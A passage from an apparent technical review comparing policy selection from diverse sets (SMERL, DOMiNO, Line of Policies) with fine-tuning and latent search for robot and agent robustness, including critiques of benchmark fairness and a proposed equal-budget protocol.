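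Fine-tuning the whole policy from the same starting point worked much worse than latent search. The researchers used TD3 with a new critic, with and without the warm-up that Zhou and colleagues recommend. On the simple bodies, the return fell much further. On the humanoid, every version lost within a few steps what the policy had learned, and didn't recover quickly. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the humanoid's observations, actions and network. ReLA trained its small additional critic only on the new episodes. Its return dipped on the simple bodies, mainly in tasks where a point moves through a maze, but rose steadily on the humanoid. A bad critic can do less harm when it controls only $z$, because the result is still one of the policies that the model learned in training.

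The gain depends on where the search starts as well as on the low dimension of the latent input. When the search began at a random $z$ instead of $z_r$, the return started lower and took much longer to catch up, if it ever did. A search from a random $z$ with a new critic found worse policies in 3 million steps than ReLA found in 200 episodes. LoLA's frozen critic hardly mattered. With a discount factor of 0.98, anything after 100 steps counts for 13% of its value, and anything after 250 steps for less than 1%.

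The results are weak evidence about damaged robots, because all 64 tasks changed only the reward and kept the physics of pretraining. A weak motor would make $\psi$'s predictions wrong, and the model may contain no policy that suits the new body. LoLA scores real runs, so it could in principle find such a policy if one exists, but these experiments don't test that.

The other limit is that LoLA's first step relies on returning the robot to the middle of a stride, with every joint at the same angle and speed as before, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot. Sikchi and colleagues call this privileged information and say that it helps to explain why LoLA was steadier than ReLA. It also makes LoLA's comparison with full fine-tuning uneven, since TD3 had no such resets. ReLA's results offer a fairer comparison with fine-tuning, and they still favour searching $z$.

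### Weaker gains in a later comparison

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, tested ReLA and LoLA against a method of their own, ZOL, that improves $z$ without any trial episodes. ZOL uses the pretrained model to estimate how often $\pi_z$ would visit each recorded state, compared with how often that state occurs in the data. This ratio, $w_z(s)$, turns the recorded rewards into an estimate of the policy's return, and ZOL searches for

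$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\left[w_z(s)\,(r(s) - \bar r)\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward. Penalties keep $z$ near its starting value and the ratios near 1. If a policy would visit a rewarding state three times as often as the data do, that reward counts three times.

| Tasks | Regression only | ReLA | LoLA | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks with simple bodies, average return | 592.5 | 585.8 | 616.9 | 627.2 |
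| 8 mazes and object-handling tasks, average success | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

ReLA and LoLA did less well here than in the original experiments. LoLA gained 4% on the simple bodies after up to 300 episodes. Two thirds of that gain came from one task, making the half-cheetah walk, where the return rose from 544 to 801. On seven of the 16 tasks, LoLA ended with a lower return than the policy it started from. ReLA's average includes larger changes in both directions, with a 28% gain over the four tasks with a four-legged robot and a 17% loss over the four with the walker.

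On the mazes and object-handling tasks, both methods ended below their starting point on average, though the differences between the averages are small compared with the spread of the results. A likely reason for the decline is that these tasks give little reward before the goal. If none of five runs reaches the goal, their scores barely differ and LoLA has almost nothing to learn from.

ZOL's lead is doubtful as well. Asadulaev and colleagues list the best search settings separately for each task. When they tried 72 combinations of settings on the same 16 tasks, the averages for each individual setting were between 593.7 and 596.5, barely above the 592.5 of the regression alone. Much of the gain to 627.2 may therefore come from tuning on the test tasks, which an agent with only a few episodes can't do. ZOL also depends on data and predictions from before the change. These remain valid when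 the reward changes but not when a motor breaks, and ZOL couldn't detect the error because it runs no trials.

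## How is robustness measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

LoLA's mixed results suggest that the design of a test can matter as much as the method. Researchers must decide what to change in the environment and by how much, how many episodes to allow, what to score, and what each method may use to prepare. Each decision can favour selection or adaptation.

### What to change

The table below lists some of the changes that Kumar and colleagues, Gaya and colleagues, and *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* used. The last column is a judgement about what each change favours.

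| Change | Range | Method tested | An agent does well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Height from 0 to 0.6 | SMERL | It has another way past |
| Sudden force | One joint, five steps, up to 1,900 units on the half-cheetah and 190 on the walker and hopper | SMERL | It regains its balance |
| Motor failure | One gap of up to 100 steps | SMERL | Its gait survives the gap |
| Motor failure | A gap every 50 steps | DOMiNO | Its gait survives many gaps |
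| Altered body | One part 25% larger and heavier, or smaller and lighter | Line of Policies | It can correct every stride slightly |
| Friction or gravity | 0.5 to 1.5 times normal | Line of Policies | It can correct every stride slightly |
| Masked sensors | 5% to 35% of readings fixed at zero | Line of Policies | It relies on sensors that still work |
| New levels | Different mazes or game levels | Line of Policies | Its behaviour carries over to new layouts |

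Two tests can both be called "motor failure" but differ in how long the failure lasts. In SMERL's test, the half-cheetah loses four of its six motors for at most 100 of its 500 steps, so a stored gait that keeps it upright until the motors return may be enough. If the failure is permanent, the best gait may be one that no healthy robot would have learned, so adaptation could help more.

The designers of a policy set can also anticipate the test. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) trained some of their policies to differ in the height of the lowest foot, and one of their tests was jumping over hurdles. This is sensible preparation if hurdles are likely, but it uses foresight, as RMA's designers do when they vary friction in the simulator. In a fair comparison, the designers on both sides have the same foresight about the test.

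Their rules also forbid retraining in the changed environment, as do those of *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (2024), which uses similar tests. This is a reasonable way to compare policy sets with each other, but it excludes adapting the weights, so a high score is not evidence that selection is better than adaptation.

### Why one size of change is not enough

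The push test on SMERL's half-cheetah shows how much the result depends on the size of the change. For each push, the table compares the policy that performed best without a push with whichever of the five performed best under that push.

| Force | Best policy from training | Best of the five | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −83.8 | −83.8 | 0 |
| 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 | 201.4 |
| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 | 385.8 |
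| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 | 144.2 |
| 900 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 | 44.2 |

A researcher who tested only at a force of 100 would conclude that the other four policies were useless, and one who tested only at 500 would greatly overrate them. An average over the sweep can also mislead, because it depends on where the sweep stops. Extending the sweep to forces at which every policy fails would bring the average gain close to zero. Publishing the whole curve is better because it lets readers look at the forces they expect to encounter.

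A sweep can also show that a change is too easy. In the same set of policies, policy 5 was the best both without an obstacle and at every obstacle height that Kumar and colleagues list, so switching to another policy after the change could not have helped. Its return was slightly higher with the obstacle at 0.5 than without one (−68.5 against −72.3).

Physical changes in different tests have no common scale, so the size of a push of 500 can't be compared with that of a 25% heavier foot. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial tasks in which every training state lies inside a cube and the best action is known for every state. Researchers can then measure exactly how far a test state lies outside the cube and how far the agent's action is from the best one. Across three standard algorithms, performance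 fell by an average of 1.38% in the nearest band outside the cube and 5.10% in the furthest. These drops are small partly because the test scores single actions, so errors can't accumulate over an episode. The test covers unfamiliar states but not changed physics.

### Changes that nobody could handle

If the damage makes the task impossible, every method fails and the test only adds noise. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) therefore kept a test only if at least one of a group of trained policies passed it. The share of generated tests that met this condition ranged from about 40% to about 90% across four simple video games. They then measured how hard the tests were on a separate group of policies, so that the tests were not fitted to the agents under evaluation.

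This filter seriously biases a comparison of selection with adaptation, because it excludes every change that defeats all the stored policies, which is where adaptation has the most to offer. *PACE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent redesigns a solution after hidden changes to the physics, has a filter with a different bias. Each changed task must be solvable, and the original solution must fail on it. The agent then gets 20 attempts at each of four increasingly different versions. Requiring the original solution to fail removes trivial cases, but it also means that the results can't show how often changing nothing would have been best.

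A more neutral check is to train a specialist policy in the changed environment for as long as necessary, and to keep the change in the test if the specialist succeeds, whether or not any stored policy does.

### What "k-shot" means in practice

Published protocols differ in the number of episodes they use and in their definition of a shot. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared eight ways of training diverse policies. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) studies the adaptation of robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MetaSTAR, a meta-reinforcement-learning method.

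| Protocol | How it spends the trial episodes | Total trials | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL | 5 policies, once each | 5 | The winner's average over 5 fresh episodes |
| DOMiNO | 10 policies, 10 times each | 100 | The winner's average over 40 fresh episodes |
| Line of Policies, deterministic | 5, 10 or 20 policies, once each | 5 to 20 | The winner's average return |
| Line of Policies, stochastic | 10 policies, 10 times each | 100 | The winner's average return |
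| Chalumeau and colleagues | Every policy, 100 times | 100 per policy | The highest return, after choosing by median |
| *Verify, Act, Distill* | Adapting one policy | 2 to 50 | Success on 50 separate random seeds |
| MetaSTAR | Adapting one agent | 4 before the scored one | The fifth episode |

For the three best-known policy sets, "k-shot" can therefore mean anywhere from 5 to 100 episodes. The archives that Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues show have 1,024 cells, so testing a full archive by their rule of 100 episodes per cell would take 102,400 episodes. Fine-tuning on that many episodes would not normally be called few-shot.

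The number of episodes allowed in the changed environment could alone decide the comparison, since five episodes suit selecting a policy much better than fine-tuning one. With 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, a fine-tuning method has 100,000 steps to learn from, more than SO-CMA used for a whole search.

Whether the environment involves chance also matters. Selection makes no mistakes in a deterministic simulator, an advantage that it loses on a real floor.

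### Choosing the score

DOMiNO divides the chosen policy's return in the changed environment by the return there of a single policy trained only for the task. A ratio of 2 can mean returns of 800 and 400, or returns of 20 and 10 from robots that have both practically failed. DOMiNO warns that the ratio can mislead when all methods perform about the same, and also reports the raw returns. When both returns are negative, the better policy has a ratio below 1. In the half-cheetah test with a force of 300, for example, its return divided by the worse policy's is 0.53.

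Another common measure, the drop from the training environment, favours mediocre policies, because they have less to lose. Pleiss and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between how well an agent did inside the training range and how much it lost far outside. A specialist policy provides a better reference point:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{M'}(\hat\pi_k) - R_{M'}(\pi_0)}{R_{M'}(\pi_{\text{spec}}) - R_{M'}(\pi_0)}.$$

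Here $\pi_0$ is the policy the agent would have used without any trials, and $\pi_{\text{spec}}$ is the specialist. A value of 0 means that the trials left performance unchanged, 1 means that the agent matched the specialist, and a negative value means that the trials made performance worse. If the change hardly hurts $\pi_0$, the denominator is close to zero and the raw returns are more useful.

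Some studies score the best of several attempts instead of the average. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) trains several language-model policies, draws one answer from each, and compares them with a single policy that gives the same number of answers. Its measure, pass@5, counts a problem as solved if any of five answers is right. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the expected highest reward among $k$ attempts. In its maze experiments, training methods could score similarly at small $k$ but increasingly differ as $k$ grew.

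Scoring the best attempt suits COMPASS's delivery routes, but it can reverse the ranking for a robot that has to keep walking. Suppose gait A always returns 60, while gait B returns 100 in 30% of episodes and 0 in the others. A's average return is twice B's, at 60 against 30. But the best of five attempts with B returns 83 on average, because at least one of them succeeds 83% of the time. Scoring the best attempt would therefore favour a method that takes such risks, whether it selects among policies or adapts one.

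### Tuning on the test

Researchers often tune settings on the same changes they test, and sometimes this favors competing methods. Gaya and colleagues gave competing methods the diversity weight that worked best in the test environments, but did not tune their own. They acknowledge that this makes the competing methods look better than they should. A win for their Line of Policies is therefore more convincing, but the competing methods' scores don't predict how well they would do in deployment.

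Kumar and colleagues tuned SMERL on a half-cheetah obstacle 0.2 high, which is also part of the reported sweep. They tuned two competing methods on it too, but the plain SAC policies had no diversity settings to tune. Since they kept the chosen settings for all other tests, the walker and hopper results are cleaner evidence than those for the half-cheetah's obstacle. DOMiNO avoids this overlap between tuning and testing by choosing its settings based on quality and diversity in training.

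Tuning settings on the test probably helps adaptation more than it helps selection. A selection rule has few settings beyond the number of trials per policy, whereas fine-tuning has a step size, a number of updates, a warm-up and often a critic with its own settings. The wrong step size can destroy a good policy, so choosing it with knowledge of the test removes much of the risk that a real user would face.

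### Counting the same episodes twice

SMERL and DOMiNO score the selected policy on new episodes, because its returns on the episodes used to select it overstate how good it is. Reporting the highest point of a fine-tuning learning curve creates a similar bias. An agent that can't evaluate every intermediate policy can't identify the best one, so it has to use the one it has when the budget runs out.

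*Verify, Act, Distill* adapts a policy on $K$ episodes, then evaluates it on random seeds $K$ to $K+49$, which determine the starting conditions. This keeps practice and evaluation separate, but the evaluation seeds change with $K$. The policy adapted on 2 episodes is evaluated on seeds 2 to 51, and the one adapted on 50 is evaluated on seeds 50 to 99, so part of any difference between them may come from easier starting conditions. Evaluating every policy on the same seeds, all above the largest $K$, would avoid this.

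### Costs outside the trial episodes

"Equal training" has at least three meanings in this literature. Kumar and colleagues gave the adversarially trained policy five times as many environment steps as SMERL, because it needed that many to perform as well in the normal environment. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues gave all methods the same computing budget and training time, although evolutionary methods sometimes need a hundred times as many steps as reinforcement learning. Other comparisons equalise the number of steps. Computing time is the natural measure when a fast simulator supplies the data, but steps are a better measure when the data must come from a real robot.

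Meta-reinforcement learning and RMA have a different advantage over SMERL in that they train in many environments. If the test changes resemble the training variations, the comparison mostly measures how well the designers guessed what would change at test time.

Counting only trial episodes also leaves out the computation done between them. A robot that picks among five policies only has to compare five numbers, but a damaged robot that evolves a new gait in simulation may stand still for hours before it runs a single trial episode. The time from the fault to the final policy is therefore worth reporting alongside $k$.

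A fair comparison also depends on how much information each episode provides. Reporting only the total return puts adaptation at a disadvantage. A simulator that supplies an exact reward at every step favors adaptation, because many real robots could not measure that reward.

### Two controls

A set of diverse policies may outperform a single policy because of its diversity or simply because it offers several chances. Separating these effects requires a comparison with several policies trained without a diversity objective. Kumar and colleagues included five such SAC policies, and DOMiNO included ten. In Gaya and colleagues' half-cheetah experiments, a single policy averaged 7,697 over 16 changed environments, the best of five separately trained policies averaged 9,410, and the best of five from the Line of Policies averaged 10,413. The separately trained policies thus achieved almost two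 thirds of the gain without a diversity objective, though they took five times as many training iterations.

The second control is a single policy fine-tuned on the same trial episodes. Without it, the diverse set gets $k$ episodes of experience in the changed environment while the single policy gets none. Neither the SMERL nor the DOMiNO comparison included this control. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) reports the return on unfamiliar tasks separately before and after fine-tuning, so readers can tell a good starting policy from good adaptation.

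### How many training runs

Two training runs of the same method can produce very different policies, so the uncertainty in a method's average score depends mainly on the number of runs. Testing one trained policy in 1,000 episodes gives a precise score for that policy but little information about how well the method performs across runs.

Kumar and colleagues trained each method three times, and their graphs for SMERL show a band of half a standard deviation on either side of the mean. If results follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval from three runs extends 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, five times as far as that band. The interval extends 0.72 standard deviations with 10 runs, which Gaya and colleagues used, and 0.47 with 20, which DOMiNO used. Differences that look clear in SMERL's graphs may therefore be due to chance.

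*Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* reports the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a single outlier from dominating the average, but it can hide the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. If 16 of 20 runs return 100 and the other four return 0, the mean is 80 and the interquartile mean is 100. Since fine-tuning sometimes destroys a policy, leaving out the worst quarter could make fine-tuning look considerably more robust than it is.

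### A protocol with equal budgets

The following test would treat both approaches alike.

1. **Training.** Give every method the same training environments and the same total number of steps, including any preliminary runs.
2. **Changes.** Use some kinds of change, such as obstacles and friction, only for tuning. Then fix all settings and test on five other kinds, each at five sizes.
3. **Solvability.** Train a specialist for each changed environment, and drop a change only if the specialist fails too.
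4. **Methods.** Compare six: the original policy without trials, selection from a diverse set, selection from the same number of copies without diversity, latent search, fine-tuning of one policy, and selection followed by fine-tuning.
5. **Trials.** Allow 5, 20 and 100 episodes in total, with the same resets and the same reward information for all. Each method may divide them as it likes, but has to hand over one policy.
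6. **Scoring.** Run that policy in 50 fresh episodes, with the same list of starting conditions for every method. Report the mean return, the share recovered, the worst tenth of the episodes, the falls during the trials and the time taken.
7. **Repetition.** Train every method 20 times. Average the results within each training run first, and then calculate 95% intervals for the differences between methods across runs.

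If the copies are five separate networks trained within the same total number of steps, each gets only a fifth of the training, which makes them weak baselines. One shared network with five values of $z$ and no diversity reward fits within that total, but all five copies may end up behaving alike. Running both versions, and a third with five fully trained networks that exceeds the total, would show how much the choice of baseline affects the comparison.

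The comparison requires a manageable amount of computation in simulation. Six methods, 25 changed environments and 20 training runs make 3,000 combinations. Each combination needs at most 125 trial episodes and 150 scoring episodes across the three budgets, for a maximum of 825,000 episodes. At 1,000 decisions per episode, that is 825 million decisions, about twice the 400 million that You and colleagues used to train one walking policy. Training the methods and the 25 specialists would require far more computation.

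## How well has picking the best of several policies worked?

In most published tests, the best of five or ten stored policies gets a higher return in a changed environment than a single policy trained only for return. The advantage varies widely. After a small change, the policy that was best in training is often still the best, so switching doesn't help. After a very large change, every policy in the set can fail.

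### Pushes, obstacles and failing motors

Kumar and colleagues compared SMERL's five policies with two versions of SAC, one with a single policy and one with five policies in one network but no diversity reward. SMERL did at least as well as both on all three robots and under all three kinds of change. The five SAC policies beat the single one in every test except the half-cheetah's obstacle, so part of the benefit came without any diversity reward. Adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward in every episode, without SMERL's gate, beat SMERL on the walker with failing motors and, slightly, on the walker with an obstacle. Under the largest changes, every method failed most of the tests. Each method had only three training runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

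The same researchers list the returns of all five SMERL policies from one training run per robot, for five obstacle heights and five strengths of push, or 30 changed environments in total. In 16 of them, the policy that was best in training was still the best, so trying the other four gained nothing. The gain in the table is the return of the best of the five policies minus the return of the one that was best in training.

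| Robot and change | Environments where another policy was best | Largest gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, obstacle | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah, push | 4 of 5 | 385.8 |
| Walker, obstacle | 3 of 5 | 113.1 |
| Walker, push | 2 of 5 | 87.6 |
| Hopper, obstacle | 3 of 5 | 117.4 |
| Hopper, push | 2 of 5 | 444.2 |

These gains are slightly too high, because the same figures were used to pick the best policy and to score it. The bias matters little for a gain of 444 on a robot whose best policy has a return of 664 without a push, but it could account for some of the smallest gains, which are between 20 and 40.

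An engineer could not have chosen the right policy in advance, even after testing a similar change. On the half-cheetah, policy 1 was best under a push of 300 units. Under a push of 500 it returned −868.9, fourth of the five, while policy 3 returned −283.7. Policy 3 had the lowest return in the unchanged environment, −133.1, so anyone pruning the set before deployment would have dropped it first. That low return may have been bad luck, because policy 3 returned −87.5 under a push of 100 and −79.1 with the lowest obstacle.

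### Altered bodies and unfamiliar levels

Gaya and colleagues tested the Line of Policies on a wider range of tasks. Besides the half-cheetah and the ant, they used three small control problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm and controlling a pendulum), a set of grid mazes, and FruitBot, a video game that the agent sees as an image. The table gives the average return over the changed environments of each task. Every method except the single policy had ten candidates. The researchers adapted the version of LTD3 used here to their own training algorithm.

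| Task | Changed environments | One policy | Line of Policies | DIAYN plus task reward | Same, continuous $z$ | LTD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 16 | 7,697 | 10,589 | 9,680 | – | 9,547 |
| Ant | 15 | 3,338 | 4,031 | 3,759 | – | 4,020 |
| Pole on a cart | 6 | 143.4 | 149.9 | 168.1 | 156.1 | – |
| Two-part arm | 6 | −99.7 | −93.2 | −97.0 | −93.6 | – |
| Pendulum | 3 | −52.7 | −28.9 | −47.1 | −44.0 | – |
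| Grid mazes | 6 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.248 | 0.443 | – |
| FruitBot | 3 | 11.09 | 16.38 | 11.45 | – | – |

Every set of policies beat the single policy on every task. The Line of Policies had the highest average on every task except the pole on a cart, although its leads on the ant, the two-part arm and the grid mazes were under 1%. On the half-cheetah, it beat DIAYN and LTD3 in all 16 changed environments. The results in every environment come from the same ten training runs, so this is weaker evidence than 16 independent wins would be. With friction 25% higher, for example, the Line of Policies returned 11,982 and DIAYN 10,781, a difference of about two standard errors.

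DIAYN's lead on the cart-and-pole task comes almost entirely from one of the six environments, in which the pole is twice as long. It scored 163.3 there, compared with 56.1 for the Line of Policies, and both figures varied by more than 70 between training runs. Three of the other environments were too easy to distinguish the methods, which all scored within 0.1 of the maximum of 200. Gaya and colleagues suggest that DIAYN suits this task because a policy can keep the pole upright while moving the cart left or right, so very different behaviours can all be optimal.

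Adding candidates to the Line of Policies raised its return on the half-cheetah by diminishing amounts, from 10,413 with five candidates to 10,589 with ten and 10,691 with twenty. In a test that drew up to 100 random policies from the line, the best return levelled off at around twenty policies. DIAYN's average return fell from 9,680 with ten policies to 8,933 with twenty, because it has to train every policy and did not do well at making so many both different and good. The Line of Policies trains only its two end points. Adding a third, which turns the line into a triangle, lowered the average return with ten candidates to 9,506.

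### Should the policies differ in behaviour or in weights?

Gaya and colleagues conclude that policies with different weights seem to prepare better for change than policies that behave differently in training. Kumar and colleagues reward different behaviour, but the half-cheetah results count against this approach. Five separately trained policies, with no reward for diversity, averaged 9,410, compared with 9,114 for five DIAYN policies and 9,465 for five LTD3 policies. Rewarding different behaviour therefore achieved about as much as starting from different random weights, though with much less training.

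The separately trained policies' results for individual environments may be listed in a different order from the rest of the table. As printed, the best of five policies returns less than the average single policy under two of the changes, which is very unlikely. Both discrepancies disappear if that column is in alphabetical order. The order doesn't affect the overall average.

The results for the ant are less favourable to different weights. This table again shows the best of ten candidates. The weight after DIAYN's name is how much its diversity reward counted in training.

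| Change to the ant's environment | One policy | Line of Policies | LTD3 | DIAYN, weight 0.1 | DIAYN, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 1.5 times normal | 7,505 | 7,589 | 7,846 | 7,860 | 6,788 |
| Friction half of normal | 2,747 | 4,918 | 4,545 | 4,527 | 3,001 |
| Gravity 1.5 times normal | 380 | 1,711 | 874 | 921 | 4,564 |
| Gravity half of normal | −520 | 11 | −149 | −56 | 6 |
| 5% to 35% of sensor readings masked (average) | 1,610 | 2,330 | 2,350 | 1,933 | 2,165 |
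| All 15 environments (average) | 3,338 | 4,031 | 4,020 | 3,833 | 3,759 |

Masking sensors is the most direct test of the argument for different weights, that one policy may rely on a sensor another ignores. The Line of Policies beat both versions of DIAYN in this test, but LTD3 did just as well, even though it rewards differences in states and actions and has no term for the weights. DIAYN with a continuous $z$ also nearly matched the Line of Policies in the grid mazes and on the two-part arm. Some of the Line of Policies' advantage on other tasks may therefore come from having a continuous range of policies, and some from leaving the task reward unchanged.

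The ranking reverses under heavier gravity. DIAYN with a weight of 1 had lost almost a third of the return in training, but it returned 4,564 while the Line of Policies returned 1,711. DIAYN's results varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 2,033), but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Policies too slow or cautious to be useful in normal conditions may be the only ones that still walk when the robot weighs 50% more. If so, how much return the designer gives up for diversity matters more than the dispute over behaviour and weights, and the best amount depends on how severe the change will be.

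### DOMiNO on altered walkers

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* reports a larger relative gain. The researchers trained ten policies to make a simulated walker stand or walk, then changed its body and physics in four ways or made two motors fail repeatedly. The best DOMiNO policy did about as well as a single policy trained for return when the changes were small, and got 1.5 to 2 times the return when they were larger. Its return still fell as the changes grew, but more slowly than the other methods' returns did.

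In the DOMiNO experiments, ten policies trained in the same way but without a diversity reward did no better than one. The researchers conclude that such training produces the same policy ten times. This seems to contradict the half-cheetah results, where five policies trained without a diversity reward did much better than one. The network designs may explain the difference. Gaya and colleagues trained five separate networks from different starting points, which can lead to different policies. DOMiNO's ten policies share a network, which can behave the same way for every $z$. Kumar and colleagues' five SAC policies also shared a network and still tended to do better than a single policy, but this could partly be chance because there were only three training runs.

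The DOMiNO experiments included a version of SMERL that used DOMiNO's distance between policies. This version did worse than DOMiNO in the main comparison, where the researchers had chosen its diversity weight, 0.5, from results in the unchanged environment. With a weight of 1, it matched DOMiNO in the changed environments. The method used to produce a set of policies may therefore hardly matter once the set contains good and different ones. But a user who can't test on the real change would have picked the worse weight, which is a practical argument for DOMiNO. The paper does not claim that DOMiNO outperforms earlier methods.

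The main results used 100 trial episodes, but about 30, or three per policy, were enough to beat the single policy. Returns improved little with more trials.

The researchers also tested a two-legged walker from a different simulator. They resized parts of its legs at random by up to 35%, or put stumps, pits or stairs in its path. Diversity helped with altered legs, stumps and pits, but made little difference on stairs. All three obstacles sharply reduced return even with ten policies to choose from, whereas altered legs reduced it gradually.

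### Five policies against a large archive

Chalumeau and colleagues made much larger changes when they compared eight ways to train diverse policies. They set the strength of one leg's motors to 20 values between zero and 4.5 times normal, and varied gravity in 20 steps, for an ant, a walker and a half-cheetah. Four of the methods used evolution to fill an archive of policies, and two of those also used policy gradients. The other four trained five policies in one network, using either SMERL's gate or a plain sum of task and diversity rewards.

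When the change was below 50%, the two archive methods that used gradients matched the methods with five policies, and the two without gradients did worse. An archive method was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases, which were the strongest and weakest motor and gravity settings for each of the three robots. When gravity fell to a quarter of its normal value, PGA-MAP-Elites, which adds policy gradients to MAP-Elites, lost at most 40% of its return, while the methods with five policies lost at least 60%.

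A method that loses a smaller percentage of its performance can still perform worse than one that loses more. On the ant, plain MAP-Elites lost no more than 20% across the whole range of gravity, while most other methods lost at least 70% at the extremes. But MAP-Elites had reached only 425 in normal gravity, so a 20% loss leaves 340. SMERL had reached 1,710, so a 70% loss would leave 513.

The archives also had far more candidates, up to about a thousand compared with five, and the researchers tested each one 100 times before picking the best. The archive methods used more simulated experience in training too, 110 million to 1.6 billion steps compared with about 10 million. The results therefore show that an archive often contains a policy that works after an extreme change, but not that a damaged robot could find it.

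How many trials it would need depends on how many policies survive the change. If a share $q$ of them still work and the robot tries $k$ at random, the chance that it tries at least one working policy is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If a robot tries 20 policies at random, the chance that at least one still works is 64% when one policy in 20 works and 18% when one in 100 does. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's count of the policies that withstand a change in the robot's mass gives an estimate of this fraction, $q$, but the best return in an archive does not. A robot that starts with good predictions of how well each policy will perform, as in Intelligent Trial and Error, can do much better than one that picks at random.

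Chalumeau and colleagues also compared SMERL with the plain sum of rewards. When the ant's motors were within 25% of normal strength, SMERL's best policy had a return over 20% higher than the plain sum's. When motor strength differed from normal by more than 60%, the plain sum did as well or better. SMERL's gate probably keeps its policies good but close to normal walking. The ant's results under heavy gravity show the same pattern with a different simulator setup and different training algorithms, which makes the pattern more convincing.

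### Only the useful differences

Some policies in a diverse set can be wasted on unwanted behaviour, such as rolling along the ground. DiR, the method in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), lets the designer choose which differences count. It trains policies one after another and rewards each new one for moving in ways that models of the earlier policies would not predict. The designer gives these models only part of the robot's state, leaving out the parts that should vary, such as the positions of the leg joints, and including those that should not, such as the tilt of the body.

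Xu and colleagues report that DiR outperformed earlier methods, including SMERL and ten separately trained policies, across a wide range of changes. The tests covered broken leg joints, altered physics and failed sensors on four robots. Each method trained ten policies in each of eight runs, and the agent then tried all ten for several episodes and kept the best. In training, a simulated walker learned to hop both on two feet and on one leg, with no marked loss of return.

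Hiding the leg joints requires knowing that different ways of using the legs will help. This is a safe assumption for a robot that may break a leg. Hiding those joints would be less useful for a failure in the part of the body that the designer kept the same.

### Several policies, different policies and trials

An agent with a diverse set of policies has three advantages over an agent with a single policy: it has several policies, they differ from each other, and it gets trial episodes to choose among them. Most published comparisons measure these advantages together. For example, when the best of five separately trained policies beats a single one, the gain includes both the benefit of having five policies and the benefit of being allowed to test them.

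The individual returns of the SMERL policies let us separate the two. The table compares three agents that have the same five policies. The first keeps the policy that was best in training, the second switches to one of the five at random, and the third has found the best of the five through trials.

| Robot and push | Keep the best from training | Pick at random (average) | Pick the best after trials |
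|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 500 | −669.5 | −709.3 | −283.7 |
| Walker, 50 | 787.6 | 405.8 | 787.6 |
| Walker, 70 | 474.8 | 215.5 | 513.9 |
| Hopper, 70 | 376.3 | 564.3 | 630.0 |
| Hopper, 90 | 191.0 | 522.3 | 635.2 |

On the half-cheetah, the whole gain depends on the trials, since a random pick does slightly worse than staying with the original policy. On the walker, a random pick cuts the return by at least half. On the hopper, most of the gain comes from switching from the original policy to almost any other, and the trials add less. An agent can't determine which of these situations it is in without trials. But trials don't help if the policies are identical, and DOMiNO's ten policies without a diversity reward were nearly identical. The benefits of diversity and of trials therefore can't be calculated separately and added up.

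More reliable training may also explain part of the gain over a single policy. The standard deviation of the single half-cheetah policy's return across training runs was above 1,400 in 15 of the 16 changed environments. For the Line of Policies with five candidates, it was never above 800. Some single policies had probably learned a poor way of running before the environment changed. Picking the best of five separately trained policies avoids most such failures even in a normal environment, so part of the gain may not reflect robustness to change.

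None of these tests shows whether using the trial episodes to improve one policy would have worked better. The papers on SMERL, the Line of Policies and DOMiNO do not compare their methods with a fine-tuned policy, even in their appendices, and Chalumeau and colleagues ruled out retraining. Gaya and colleagues cite the resources fine-tuning requires as a reason for their method, but did not measure them. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing their trial of every policy with a gradient-based search, which would combine selection with adaptation.

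## Which does better on the same budget?

*Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with a search through diverse policies on 17 simulated tasks, giving both the same time on the same hardware. The papers on SMERL, the Line of Policies and DOMiNO don't include this comparison. The search did better in almost every case. However, even the smallest budget allowed more than a hundred attempts, and the test problems were of the same kind as those in training.

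### Seventeen tasks for teams of agents

In each task, several agents have to cooperate although each sees only part of its surroundings. In 13 tasks, robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. In two others, agents connect points on a circuit board without crossing another agent's path, and the last two are battles from the strategy game StarCraft. The researchers chose tasks on which no existing method did well.

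They trained policies with three algorithms until performance stopped improving. The strongest of these algorithms was Sable, which uses a sequence model to control the whole team. Each policy could then use extra attempts at a new problem in four ways:

- Repeated sampling runs the same policy again and again, and random variation in its actions gives different results.
- Tree search extends several partial solutions, plays each out to the end and keeps the most promising.
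- Fine-tuning updates the policy's weights by policy gradient after each batch of attempts.
- COMPASS searches 16 latent numbers with CMA-ES while the weights stay fixed.

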